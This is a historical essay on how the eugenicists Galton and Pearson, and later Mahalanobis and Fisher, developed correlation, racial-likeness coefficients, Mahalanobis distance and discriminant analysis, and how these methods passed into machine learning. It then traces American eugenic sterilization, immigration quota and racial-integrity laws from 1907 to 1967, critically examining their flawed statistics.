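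Galton's work on inheritance was more careful. In 1875 he sent friends packets of sweet pea seeds, sorted by size, to grow for him. The offspring of large seeds were larger than average, but by only about a third as much as their parents. He later compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 sets of parents, after multiplying each woman's height by 1.08. Children differed from the average by about two-thirds as much as their parents did, so couples who averaged three inches above the mean had children who averaged two inches above it. Galton called this regression towards mediocrity and thought that ancestral type was pulling the children back. The data do not require any such pull, because very tall children also have parents who are, on average, closer to the mean than the children are.

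The slope of a regression line depends on the units and spread of the two measurements. In 1888 Galton found that if he expressed each measurement in units of its own spread, the slope came out the same in both directions. That common slope is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Among some 350 men he had measured in London, height and forearm length correlated at 0.8, while height and head length correlated at only 0.35. Pearson published the modern formula in 1896:

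r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / (n · sₓ · sᵧ)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two measurements, sₓ and sᵧ are their standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), and n is the number of people. Galton immediately applied the idea to the French police system of identifying prisoners by body measurements. He pointed out that tall men generally have long forearms, so measuring both narrows the search less than it would if height and forearm length were independent. Forty years later, statisticians raised the same objection to Pearson's method of comparing races.

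Galton also averaged faces, starting in 1877. He lined up photographs by the eyes and mouth and exposed each one briefly on the same plate, so that shared features came out sharp and individual ones blurred. He began with portraits of convicts supplied by the director of English prisons, hoping to see the face of the criminal type. The composites looked more respectable than the men in them, and Galton admitted that the villainous features had averaged out. In the 1880s he made composites of Jewish schoolboys, judged them the best he had produced, and presented them as a picture of the Jewish type. But the procedure gives a plausible face for any set of portraits, whether or not the people have anything in common, so the face cannot show that the type exists.

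### Pearson's coefficient of racial likeness

Galton paid for eugenics research at the University of London and left money for a professorship. Pearson, a mathematician at University College London, took up the post in 1911. He believed that nations advanced through a struggle between races. In the first volume of the *Annals of Eugenics*, the journal he founded in 1925, he and Margaret Moul used a study of Jewish schoolchildren in London to argue that Jewish immigrants were, on average, physically and mentally inferior to the native population.

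His work on skulls was more technical. Anthropologists of the time relied heavily on the trained eye, and Pearson thought their samples too small and their conclusions arbitrary. Clever (2020), in *The Lives and Afterlives of Skulls*, describes how he tried to move the work of racial classification into formulas that would give the same answer whoever used them. The most ambitious was the coefficient of racial likeness, which first appeared in a 1921 paper by his student Miriam Tildesley on 142 skulls from Burma. It combines all the measurements of two samples into one number:

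C = (1/M) · Σ [ (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · ((m₁ − m₂) / σ)² ] − 1

M is the number of measurements, such as skull length and nose breadth. For each one, m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two samples, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of skulls, and σ is the standard deviation within a race. The term in square brackets is the squared difference between the averages, divided by the squared difference that chance alone would produce on average. If both samples come from the same population, each term averages 1, so subtracting 1 makes C average zero.

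Few samples were big enough to give a reliable σ, so Pearson's laboratory took its values from one series of about 1,800 Egyptian skulls and used them for every population. It also assumed that the measurements were uncorrelated. Pearson (1926), in *On the coefficient of racial likeness*, recognized that a proper test would allow for correlation but said that the labour would be prohibitive, which was fair when people did the arithmetic by hand. By 1926 his laboratory had worked out more than 760 coefficients.

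Pearson graded the results on a scale from 1 (close association) to 31 (wide divergence), and his colleagues read a high value as a sign that two races had separated long ago. Geoffrey Morant, the laboratory's main researcher on race, used the coefficient on 32 Tibetan skulls. Because some of them resembled skulls from remote Pacific islands, he proposed that a primitive human type had once been scattered across the globe.

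These readings wrongly treat C as a distance. When the averages of two samples always differ by exactly half a standard deviation on every measurement, C still changes with the number of skulls.

| Skulls in each sample | Coefficient of racial likeness | Mean squared difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 36.5 | 0.25 |

With 20 skulls from each, the two races rank as closely related on Pearson's scale. With 300 from each, their coefficient is above the top of the scale, though the skulls are no more different. Fisher explained the mistake to anthropologists in 1936. He wrote that the coefficient tests whether two samples could have come from one population, and that a very high value shows only that the samples were larger than the test needed.

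According to Clever, Pearson recommended the coefficient partly because its results broadly agreed with what anthropologists already believed. When Frank Cleaver, a student in the laboratory, compared series of jawbones, 6 of his 136 comparisons showed no significant difference between groups that he expected to be distinct races, and he concluded that the method was inefficient for jaws. Carl Seltzer, a Harvard anthropologist and the coefficient's harshest critic, made several sound statistical objections in 1937. He also dismissed it for giving results he considered absurd, such as that two groups of English skulls were no closer to each other than English skulls were to Chinese ones. Both men had decided which races existed before they did the calculations, and would have rejected any formula that gave a different answer.

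### Mahalanobis and the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta

The better measure came from work on a different question in Calcutta. Mahalanobis was a physicist at Presidency College when Nelson Annandale, director of the Zoological Survey of India, gave him measurements of 200 men to analyse. The men were Anglo-Indians, mostly clerks, engineers and overseers, whom Annandale's team had measured at the Indian Museum between 1916 and 1919. According to the introduction to the first part of Mahalanobis's *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, the Government of India had recently adopted the label "Anglo-Indian" for people of mixed Indian and European ancestry to replace "Eurasian", which had acquired unwelcome associations.

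*Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (Mahalanobis, 1931) explains in the second part of the study why it had taken so long. Annandale wanted to know whether new races arise when old ones merge. He had tried to exclude anyone with a "Negro" or "Mongoloid" parent or grandparent, though he doubted that he had caught everyone with "Mongoloid" ancestry. Mahalanobis first hoped to find traces of the two parent populations in the shape of the data, since a mixture of two very different groups may produce a curve with two humps. But a sample of 200 is too small to show this. A single bell curve fitted the men's head lengths well enough, and Mahalanobis admitted that inexperience had made him too ambitious.

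The alternative was to compare the Anglo-Indians with other groups. Mahalanobis took about 30 castes and tribes from the measurements of the colonial official Herbert Risley and began computing Pearson's coefficient for each pair. The values made him "extremely doubtful", because they depended so strongly on the number of people measured that he could not use them to tell which groups were closer. So he dropped the factor n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) and kept the squared differences, which gave a first version of the measure he called D². This version is the column that stays at 0.25 in the table above.

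Mahalanobis put this to Pearson in London in 1927, and Pearson did not accept it. A year later, Pearson (1928) proposed a correction for sample size in *Note on standardisation of method of using the coefficient of racial likeness*. He also advised against using highly correlated measurements and suggested that a coefficient below 3 probably marked no real racial difference. Mahalanobis was pleased and remarked that the corrected coefficient would give practically the same results as D². He still thought D² was preferable, because he had worked out how much it would vary by chance from sample to sample.

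Better formulas did not make unreliable measurements comparable. Mahalanobis decided that more than 70% or 80% of leading anthropologists' published measurements were probably useless for comparison, because each anthropologist had measured living people in his own way. Risley's figures were full of misprints and copying errors, and Mahalanobis's staff spent years rechecking about 59,000 measurements and 47,000 indices. According to the mathematics history site MacTutor, his early analysis found that the Anglo-Indians resembled a mixture of Europeans with people from Bengal and the Punjab, and that the mixture was more with higher castes than lower ones. Mahalanobis never made the full comparison. He wrote in the third part of the study, *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (1940), that it "must be abandoned for the present".

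### Two correlated traits

The first D² still ignored correlation. Mahalanobis put that right in 1936 with what he called the generalized distance:

D² = dᵀS⁻¹d

Here d is the list of differences between the two groups' averages, and dᵀ is the same list written as a row. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies within a group and how much each pair of traits varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that repeat each other.

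Take height and forearm length, which correlated at 0.8 in Galton's data, and measure both in standard deviations. Suppose the people in group A are on average one standard deviation taller than those in group B, with forearms one standard deviation longer. An analyst who treated the traits as independent would add the squares and get 1² + 1² = 2. With the correlation included, S and its inverse are

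S = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

S⁻¹ = (1 / 0.36) · [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows and 0.36 is 1 − 0.8². Then

D² = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 0.4 / 0.36 ≈ 1.11

Most of the forearm difference is what anyone would expect from the difference in height, so it adds little. Now suppose that group A is taller but has *shorter* forearms, again by one standard deviation each. The sum of squares is still 2, but the sign of the last term changes:

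D² = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 3.6 / 0.36 = 10

Tall people with short forearms are rare within either group, so a group that has this combination on average really is different. Pearson's method would have given the same score if the group's forearms had been longer than the other group's by the same amount, instead of shorter.

For two traits with correlation r whose group means each differ by one standard deviation, D² is 2/(1 + r) if one group has the higher mean on both traits and 2/(1 − r) if each group has the higher mean on one. Without correlation, it is 2. Mahalanobis's 1940 paper gives the correlations among seven measurements of the Anglo-Indian men. Among the adults, nose length and upper face length correlated at 0.63, since the nose takes up much of the upper face. No other correlation exceeded 0.4, at which D² would be 1.43 or 3.33. Pearson's assumption of no correlation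 was therefore less unreasonable for heads than for height and forearms, though small errors accumulate when a formula combines thirty or forty measurements.

D² uses one covariance matrix for both groups, as Pearson had used one set of standard deviations for all groups, so it works poorly if the groups vary in different ways.

### Fisher's discriminant function

Fisher succeeded Pearson as Galton Professor of Eugenics in 1933 and took over the *Annals of Eugenics*. In a paper published there, *The Use of Multiple Measurements in Taxonomic Problems*, Fisher (1936) asked which combination of measurements best tells two groups apart, rather than how far apart the groups are.

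The combination is a weighted sum, X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one weight for each measurement. Fisher looked for the weights that make the difference between the two groups' average scores as large as possible compared with the spread of scores within a group. The squared ratio is

(wᵀd)² / (wᵀSw)

and it is largest when w is proportional to S⁻¹d. With those weights, its value is dᵀS⁻¹d, which is exactly D². So Mahalanobis's distance is the gap between two groups as seen along Fisher's best line. Del Giudice (2017), a psychologist who recommends D for describing group differences, reads it in this way: if D is 1, the groups' averages are one standard deviation apart on that line.

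In the height and forearm example, the first case gives both measurements equal weight, so the best score roughly measures overall size. D is 1.05, and if the groups have equal numbers of people and bell-shaped distributions, a cut-off halfway between them puts about 30% of people in the wrong group. In the second case the weights are equal and opposite, so the score is height minus forearm length. D is then 3.16, and the error falls to about 6%.

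Fisher demonstrated the method on data collected by the botanist Edgar Anderson, who had measured the length and width of the petals and sepals of 50 flowers from each of three iris species. *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023) shows that the later extension of the method to several groups misclassifies only two of the 150 flowers. Fisher also tested a theory that one species was a hybrid of the other two by checking whether its average lay at the expected point between theirs.

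Botanists could check the iris species by counting chromosomes, 38 in one and 70 in another, so the labels had support outside the petal measurements. Nobody had a similar check on the labels for Pearson's skulls, such as "Oriental" or "Northern Mongolian". These were usually based on where a collector had found the skull and on a prior view about who lived there.

Fisher's paper on irises opens by mentioning two researchers who had already applied the idea at his suggestion. E. S. Martin had used it to study sex differences in jawbones, and Mildred Barnard had used it to study changes over time in dated series of Egyptian skulls. According to the biography of Fisher by his daughter Joan Fisher Box, which Mardia quotes, the most direct application was deciding whether a newly found skull belonged to one population or another.

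### What passed into machine learning

Some of these methods are still used almost unchanged. Linear discriminant analysis, which descends from Fisher's 1936 paper, is included in standard machine learning software, and students still practise on the paper's iris data. In 1997 Peter Belhumeur and colleagues used it for face recognition, under the name "Fisherfaces", to find the combinations of pixels that best separate one person's photographs from another's. Mahalanobis distance, still calculated with the formula Mahalanobis published in 1936, is a common way to detect data unlike a system's training data. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) took a trained neural network's internal values for each image, calculated an average for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and flagged any new image that was far from every average.

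Other connections are looser. Mardia presents kernel classifiers, decision trees and neural networks as newer ways to do what Fisher's discriminant does. All of them assign cases to groups after learning from labelled examples, but neural networks grew out of simplified models of nerve cells in the 1940s and 1950s, not out of Fisher's work. The final layer of an image classifier computes weighted sums, much like a discriminant function, but training sets the weights by a different procedure and also shapes the features being weighted. Galton's composites resemble the average faces in modern image research, and his hope of seeing a criminal type resembles the claim that classifiers can judge character from a face, but the modern techniques do not derive from his.

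### Whether eugenic assumptions survive in the methods

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, a media scholar at Simon Fraser University, argues in *Discriminating Data* (2021) that predictive software inherited assumptions as well as methods from eugenic statistics. Galton and Pearson used correlation to trace traits that they believed heredity fixed and social reform could not change, so they treated past patterns as forecasts. Chun sees the same reasoning in predictive software, which developers train on past data and then judge by how well it predicts other past data. If the past was discriminatory, the system that scores best will carry the discrimination forward, and decisions based on it will help make its predictions come true.

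There is good evidence that eugenic aims affected at least one choice of method. In *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined a dispute between Pearson and his former assistant George Udny Yule over how to measure association between categorical variables, such as vaccination and survival. Yule computed his measure directly from the four counts. Pearson assumed that each pair of categories divided a hidden, normally distributed variable, and he estimated the correlation between the two hidden variables. MacKenzie argues that Pearson chose this method because he needed a figure he could compare with the correlations for height. It let him report that siblings resembled each other as much in their teachers' ratings of ability as in physical traits, with correlations of about 0.5, and conclude that heredity governed both alike. The conclusion does not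 follow, because siblings also share a home. Psychologists still use Pearson's measure, and it works where a hidden scale is plausible.

Pearson had influences other than eugenics. Stern (2018), in *Karl Pearson and the Logic of Science*, traces his habit of describing patterns without asking for causes to a philosophical position he set out in a novel in 1880, before he worked on heredity. Critics of prediction without causal understanding could blame that position as readily as eugenics.

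A method's origin does not determine whether it is valid. The least-squares calculation behind most regression lines came from astronomers tracking comets and planets, and Galton named it regression and applied it to heredity. The proof that Fisher's weights are the best ones applies equally to measurements of flowers and skulls. Researchers have even used these tools for the opposite of their old purpose of comparing races. In 2020 Debarghya Mukherjee and colleagues used a Mahalanobis-type distance to decide which people count as similar in a fairness test, and adjusted it to ignore the directions in the data associated with race or sex.

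Mahalanobis does not fit easily into any simple genealogy. He studied how populations had mixed, had no breeding programme to promote, and developed his distance by correcting Pearson's. Yet his work also provides some of the best evidence for Chun's argument. In 1949 he, the statistician C. R. Rao, the anthropologist D. N. Majumdar and a census official published a survey of 22 castes, tribes and other groups in the United Provinces of northern India. They used his distance, D², to sort the groups into Brahman, artisan and tribal clusters.

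Gould argues in *Measuring Hierarchy* that this gave an old hierarchy new statistical backing, and that the problem was how the team gathered its data. Local officials had helped to pick the people whom Majumdar measured. If they drew each caste from one or two villages, people of the same caste may have looked alike partly because they were neighbours. Two groups that the colonial government had classed as "Criminal Tribes" also came out unexpectedly close to the Brahmans. The team explained this away by suggesting that their fine features let them move unnoticed among the high castes. In a later article, *Measuring Race, Space and the Citizen* (2024), Gould links the persistence of racial thinking about caste to the new state's concern with who belonged to the nation.

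D² gives a distance between any two groups, whether Brahmans and artisans or people born in March and people born in June, and that distance does not show whether the division was worth making. Every method that starts from labels, including the fairness tests that compare racial groups, still assumes that its division is worth making. Correlation needs no groups and relies much less on this assumption. Chun's criticism of forecasting from a discriminatory past is strong, but it applies equally to methods that eugenicists had no part in developing, so correlation's eugenic origins do little to support it.

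### Decisions about the names

UCL had housed Galton's laboratory and Pearson's and Fisher's chairs. It opened an inquiry into its links with eugenics in 2018, after journalists reported that a lecturer had been hosting private conferences there at which some speakers defended eugenic ideas. The inquiry reported in early 2020, but some of its members refused to sign the report, partly because it had not dealt with the conferences. In June 2020 UCL removed Galton's name from a lecture theatre and Pearson's from a lecture theatre and a building, and in January 2021 it formally apologized for its part in promoting eugenics. It also dropped Fisher's name from a centre for computational biology.

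The Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies, a joint body of North American societies, retired its R. A. Fisher Award and Lectureship in June 2020 and replaced it with a Distinguished Achievement Award. The Society for the Study of Evolution renamed its Fisher prize, and Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, decided to remove a window commemorating him. The Galton Institute, founded as the Eugenics Education Society, became the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021.

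The decisions about Fisher met the most resistance. In the journal *Heredity* in 2021, the geneticist Walter Bodmer, a former student of Fisher's, and colleagues argued that Fisher's eugenics concerned differences in family size between British social classes, that he supported only voluntary sterilization, and that he was not a racist. The last claim is the hardest to sustain, because when UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, circulated a statement on race in the early 1950s, Fisher objected that human groups differ profoundly in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development. A memorial lecture in his name continues, and Mardia's article began as the fortieth lecture, given in Oxford in 2022.

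The renamings did not change the methods. The *Annals of Eugenics* had already become the *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, and its old volumes are online. Fisher's iris paper now carries a notice warning that much eugenic research reflected prejudice against disabled people and racial and ethnic minorities.

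## Eugenic law in the United States, 1907 to 1967

Galton and Pearson promoted eugenics mainly through books, journals and university posts. American eugenicists also worked with legislators, and by 1924 they had helped shape laws on sterilization, immigration and marriage. Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilization law in 1907. In 1924 Congress set immigration quotas by national origin, and on 20 March Virginia enacted two laws, one on compulsory sterilization and one defining who was white. Compulsory sterilization was the eugenicists' own idea, but the immigration and marriage laws rested largely on older racial law, to which eugenicists added a hereditary justification and new methods of record-keeping.

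### The Eugenics Record Office

The biologist Charles Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office in 1910 at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, to collect evidence of how human traits pass through families. Harry Laughlin ran its daily operations until it closed in 1939. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Eugenics Record Office Collection*, he already knew a great deal about breeding experiments, especially with thoroughbred horses.

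The office trained field workers, most of them young women, and sent many of them to asylums, orphanages and poorhouses. *The Study of Human Heredity*, by Davenport, Laughlin and colleagues, describes the routine. A field worker interviewed a patient, who gave her the names and addresses of relatives. The worker then visited the family home and questioned relatives, friends and the family doctor. If a question might spoil the mood, she left it for another visit.

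She then turned the answers into codes. Eugenics Archive's *Family Trait Forms* describes the *Trait Book* of 1912, which numbered thousands of physical and behavioural characteristics, and a 1915 manual of standard symbols for marking them on pedigree charts. The traits included feeble-mindedness, criminality and poverty. Families also sent in forms about themselves, some hoping for advice on marriage. One surviving sheet, listed in Eugenics Archive's *American Philosophical Society*, records the inheritance of "civic leadership, combined with religious leadership".

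A pedigree chart can show that a trait recurs in a family, but not why. Children can inherit poverty as well as genes from their parents, and the chart looks the same whichever one causes the trait. The coding was also unreliable, because field workers recorded traits for people they had never met, some long dead, based on what a relative or neighbour told them. Like a census taker's entry for race, each coded trait was one person's judgement of another, and assigning it a number made it look more reliable.

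### Compulsory sterilization

Laughlin concluded that most states with sterilization laws hardly used them because the laws were badly drafted, and in 1922 he published a model statute. Wellerstein reproduces the text in *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*. The statute covered the "socially inadequate", people who persistently failed to support themselves as useful members of society, whatever the cause. Laughlin, who had epilepsy himself, listed ten classes: the feeble-minded, insane, criminal, epileptic, alcoholic, diseased, blind, deaf, deformed and dependent, the last of which included orphans and paupers.

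The statute applied to people regardless of race. A "State Eugenicist" would survey the whole population, including people outside institutions, and bring names before a court. A person qualified for sterilization if at least a quarter of his or her possible children would probably be socially inadequate, or if at least half would inherit a gene for some inferior quality, even without showing it.

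The rule about inherited genes covered many healthy people. Suppose that a condition appears only in people with two copies of a gene variant, and that the variant makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene. With random mating, q² of the population is affected and 2q(1 − q) are healthy carriers with one copy. If q is 0.1, 1% of people are affected and 18% are carriers. A carrier passes the variant to half of his or her children on average, which meets Laughlin's test. His statute would therefore have covered 19% of the population to prevent a condition that affected 1%.

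Sterilizing only affected people would have achieved little. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated that it would take 22 generations, more than five centuries, to reduce a recessive condition from one person in 100 to one in 1,000 this way. Most of the conditions on Laughlin's list do not come from a single gene, so even this calculation overstates how much sterilization would have reduced them.

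Virginia based its 1924 law on Laughlin's model but limited it to inmates of state institutions. The superintendent of an institution would petition its board to sterilize an inmate, who could appeal to the courts. To test the law, officials at the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old white woman who had recently had a daughter and whose mother was also an inmate.

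In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilize Carrie Buck by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion, which is best known for the sentence "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." He wrote that Virginia had followed its procedure carefully. The legislature had declared that heredity played an important part in insanity and "imbecility", and the trial court had found that Buck would probably have "socially inadequate offspring", a phrase from Laughlin's model law. Holmes saw no legal ground to reject either finding. He compared the operation to compulsory vaccination, and he dismissed the complaint that the law applied only to people in institutions, since a state could start with them.

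The facts behind that sentence were wrong. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's lawyer was a former member of the Colony's board and called no witnesses for her. Laughlin testified in writing and never met her. Buck became pregnant after a relative of her foster parents raped her. The evidence against her daughter Vivian was mostly a social worker's impression that the baby did not look quite normal, and Vivian later made her school's honour roll. The Colony sterilized Buck in October 1927.

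Hanna and colleagues note that 23 of the 48 states had sterilization laws in 1926. More states passed them after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Buck v. Bell*, which the Court has never overturned. Tabery, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah*, report that over 60,000 people were sterilized in 32 states. Wellerstein gives a total of more than 64,000, and *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* gives almost 70,000.

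The racial pattern of sterilization varied by state. Tabery and colleagues identified 830 people whom Utah sterilized between 1925 and 1974. Race was recorded for 680 of them, of whom 665 were white. Nicole Novak and colleagues reported in 2018 that California institutions had recommended Latina women for sterilization at a rate 59% higher than other women, and Latino men at a rate 23% higher than other men. They inferred who was Latino from Spanish surnames. By 1961 geneticists had undermined the claim that sterilization would eliminate disability or crime, so Utah's legislators removed the heredity requirement and allowed sterilization of anyone judged unlikely to be a fit parent.

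### The immigration quotas

Congress first capped European immigration in 1921, at 3% of the number of people of each nationality whom the 1910 census had counted as foreign-born. The Immigration Act of 1924 replaced this with two formulas. Immigration History's *Immigration Act of 1924 (Johnson-Reed Act)* reprints them. For the first few years,

quota = 2% × (foreign-born people of that nationality in the 1890 census)

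and after that,

quota = 150,000 × (inhabitants in 1920 with that national origin) / (all inhabitants in 1920)

with a minimum of 100 under each.

Basing quotas on the 1890 census reduced southern and eastern European immigration quotas much more than lowering the percentage from 3% to 2% did, because most immigrants from those regions had arrived after 1890. Université Lyon 2's *Immigration Act 1924* gives Italy's quota as 42,057 before the Act and 3,845 after it. The lower percentage alone would have cut it only to about 28,000.

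The 1890 base first appeared in a report by a eugenics committee under Madison Grant, a New York lawyer whose book *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916) divided Europeans into superior Nordics and inferior Alpines and Mediterraneans. Its members included Albert Johnson, who also chaired the House immigration committee and gave the Act one of its names. Laughlin, who advised Johnson's House committee, wrote that the country would now see an immigrant as "a parent of future-born American citizens".

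Basing quotas on a census 34 years out of date looked openly discriminatory. *The Architecture of Race in American Immigration Law* (Ngai, 1999) explains that Senator David Reed and John Trevor, a lobbyist and colleague of Grant, devised the second formula to answer that charge. They argued that counting only the foreign-born discriminated against native-born Americans, and that the quotas should reflect everyone's ancestry.

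The count used to set the quotas included only white people. The law excluded the descendants of slaves, Native Americans, people ineligible for citizenship and their descendants, and people from the Americas and their descendants. The Quota Board, officials led by the census statistician Joseph Hill, subtracted everyone whom the census had recorded as Black, mulatto, Chinese, Japanese or South Asian, including citizens. Ngai estimates that counting African Americans would have given African countries about 13,000 places a year. China, Japan and India each received the minimum quota of 100, but Chinese, Japanese and Indian people could not use these places because, after *Ozawa* and *Thind*, the law treated them as ineligible for citizenship.

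The board then had to work out the ancestry of about 95 million white Americans, but it lacked most of the data, so Hill filled the gaps with assumptions. The 1790 census had not recorded origin, the government kept no immigration records before 1820, and the census did not identify the foreign-born until 1850.

Hill began with a 1909 Census Bureau study that had sorted the household heads of 1790 by surname and classified 87% of the population as English, counting many anglicized German and Irish names as English. After protests from German, Irish and Scandinavian Americans, he commissioned a better study, which cut the share of Great Britain and Northern Ireland in the colonial population from 82% to 67%. Hill thought that about half the white population of 1920 descended from colonial settlers, so a 15-point fall in that half should have cut the British quota by 7.5% of the 150,000 places,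 or about 11,000. It fell by about 10,000.

Next, the board counted fractions of ancestry. Four people who each had three English grandparents and one German grandparent counted as three English inhabitants and one German. Ngai objects that this treated nationality as passing unchanged through the blood, even though the grandchildren might be neither English nor German in any useful sense. The board was also inconsistent, because it divided European ancestry into quarters but ignored any Black or Native ancestry among people recorded as white.

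Hill also assumed that every national group had grown at the same rate since it arrived. He had reason to doubt this, because he had published a study for Congress on differences in fertility between immigrant and native-born women. Ngai finds that Hill's assumptions together favoured northern Europeans.

He defended the results by pointing out that each place stood for about 600 people, so an error of 60,000 in any group would change its quota by only 100. This argument was reasonable for Britain, but 100 places were a third of Greece's quota. Congress postponed the second formula twice. President Hoover had called the shares impossible to determine accurately, but he proclaimed them in March 1929.

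| Country | Quota from 1924 (2% of 1890 count) | Quota from 1929 (national origins) |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain and Northern Ireland | 34,007 | 65,721 |
| Germany | 51,227 | 25,957 |
| Irish Free State | 28,567 | 17,853 |
| Sweden | 9,561 | 3,314 |
| Italy | 3,845 | 5,802 |
| Greece | 100 | 307 |

The national origins formula mostly moved quota places from Germans, Irish and Scandinavians to the British, while Italians and Greeks gained slightly. Moving places from Sweden to Italy made no sense under Grant's theory. Both formulas kept quotas for southern and eastern Europe far below their 1921 level, and national origins quotas lasted until 1965.

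### Brigham and the Army tests

Many accounts of the 1924 Act also blame intelligence tests. During the First World War, psychologists tested almost two million American recruits, using a written test called Alpha for men who could read English and a picture test called Beta for the rest. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped with the testing, analysed the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He used Grant's division of Europeans into three races and concluded that Nordics were innately more intelligent than Alpines and Mediterraneans, and that Black Americans were the least intelligent of all.

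Some of the questions tested familiarity with American life. *Inventing The SAT* (Owen, 1984) quotes items that asked recruits whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, and what the Brooklyn baseball team was called. On six of the eight parts of Alpha, the most common score was zero, so those parts could not distinguish among a large share of the men.

Brigham's main evidence on immigration was that scores rose with time spent in the United States. Men who had lived there for more than 20 years scored as well as the native-born, and recent arrivals scored much lower. Brigham concluded that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the last, though the obvious explanation is that immigrants learned English and American habits. He argued that language could not be responsible, because scores on Beta, which required no English, rose as much as scores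 on Alpha. But Beta still required men to follow mimed instructions and work quickly with pencil and paper, which came more easily to those who had been to an American school. The data also could not separate the effect of years of residence from that of year of arrival, because all the men took the tests at about the same time, so one determined the other.

Psychologists raised many of these objections immediately. Edwin Boring, who had worked on the Army tests, wrote in 1923 that Brigham was probably wrong. William Bagley found that recruits from states with better schools tended to score higher. Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions* reprints part of a 1924 review by the Black educator Horace Mann Bond, who warned that the tests were becoming propaganda and urged Black students to learn exactly how they worked.

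In 1930 Brigham withdrew his conclusions because later research had shown that his method for combining scores from different tests was invalid. His study, he wrote, "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences collapses completely." Owen points out that the retraction was narrower than it sounds. Brigham discussed immigrants and people tested in a foreign language but did not mention Black Americans, and he rejected comparisons made with "existing tests", which left open the idea that races differ in intelligence. By then he had adapted the Army Alpha into the Scholastic Aptitude Test for college admissions, decades before federal agencies wrote fairness rules for tests.

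Gould had claimed that Congress continually invoked the Army data in the debates on the 1924 Act. Snyderman and Herrnstein's *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983) found one mention in more than 600 pages of floor debate, which an opponent of the bill promptly rebutted. When a lobbyist pressed Brigham's book on the Senate committee, its chairman replied that the Greeks and Romans had been Mediterraneans and had done rather well. Herrnstein was a prominent defender of intelligence testing, but the count is easy to check and seems right. Eugenicists such as Grant, Johnson and Laughlin still influenced the Act without needing test scores.

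### Virginia's Racial Integrity Act

The second law that Virginia enacted on 20 March 1924 regulated marriage. *An ACT to preserve racial integrity* (1924) defined a white person as someone with "no trace whatsoever of any blood other than Caucasian", but it also classified as white anyone with one-sixteenth or less American Indian ancestry and no other non-Caucasian ancestry.

*The New Virginia Law to Preserve Racial Integrity* (Virginia Health Bulletin, 1924) officially announced the law. According to the Library of Virginia's note on the bulletin, legislators added the exception for people with up to one-sixteenth American Indian ancestry to satisfy prominent Virginians who claimed descent from Pocahontas and the colonist John Rolfe. One-sixteenth is the equivalent of one great-great-grandparent, and Pocahontas's great-great-grandchildren, born around 1700, had already reached that fraction.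 By 1924, a descendant through a single line would have had less than one part in 500, so the exception was far wider than those families needed.

The Act also allowed white people to marry anyone whose ancestry was only white and Indian, in any proportion.

| Ancestry | White under the Act? | Free to marry a white person? |
|---|---|---|
| All European | Yes | Yes |
| One Indian great-great-grandparent, the rest European | Yes | Yes |
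| One Indian great-grandparent, the rest European | No | Yes |
| One Chinese great-great-grandparent, the rest European | No | No |
| Any Black ancestor, the rest European | No | No |

The descendants of Pocahontas could therefore have married white people without the one-sixteenth rule. They needed it in order to be white themselves.

Most of this was old law. Virginia had punished marriages between white and nonwhite people since 1691, and according to Hanna and colleagues, 41 American colonies and states had such laws at their peak. Virginia had also long defined race by fractions of ancestry. From 1887 a person with a quarter or more Black ancestry was "colored", and in 1910 legislators lowered the threshold to one-sixteenth. The rule that any trace counted, however small, brought the one-drop principle, which many white people already followed, into the marriage law.

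The Act created a new administrative system. It authorized the state registrar to issue registration certificates recording each person's "racial composition" as Caucasian, Negro, Mongolian, American Indian, Asiatic Indian, Malay or a mixture. For a mixture, the certificate also gave the generation in which the mixing had occurred. Four of these names go back to Blumenbach's list. "Asiatic Indian" was included a year after the *Thind* decision classified Indians as not white. Registration was voluntary, cost 25 cents and applied to people born before 14 June 1912, who usually had no birth certificate. The person registering signed the form, and a deliberately false statement was punishable by a year in prison. A clerk who doubted that a couple were both white had to refuse them a marriage licence until they proved it.

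Nobody could prove they were white if officials took the definition in Virginia's Racial Integrity Act literally. In November 1924 Atha Sorrels, a woman from Rockbridge County, sued after a clerk refused her a licence to marry a white man. Judge Henry Holt ruled for her. He observed that over 25 generations a person has more than 30 million ancestors, so even he could not prove that he had no alien strain. The state did not appeal, because its lawyers feared that a higher court would strike down the Act.

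### Plecker and the Virginia tribes

Walter Plecker, a doctor who ran the state's Bureau of Vital Statistics from 1912 to 1946, campaigned for the Act and then enforced it. In his 1924 instructions, described in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Instructions on Preserving Racial Integrity*, he told local registrars to make sure that nobody who registered as white had any trace of "colored blood".

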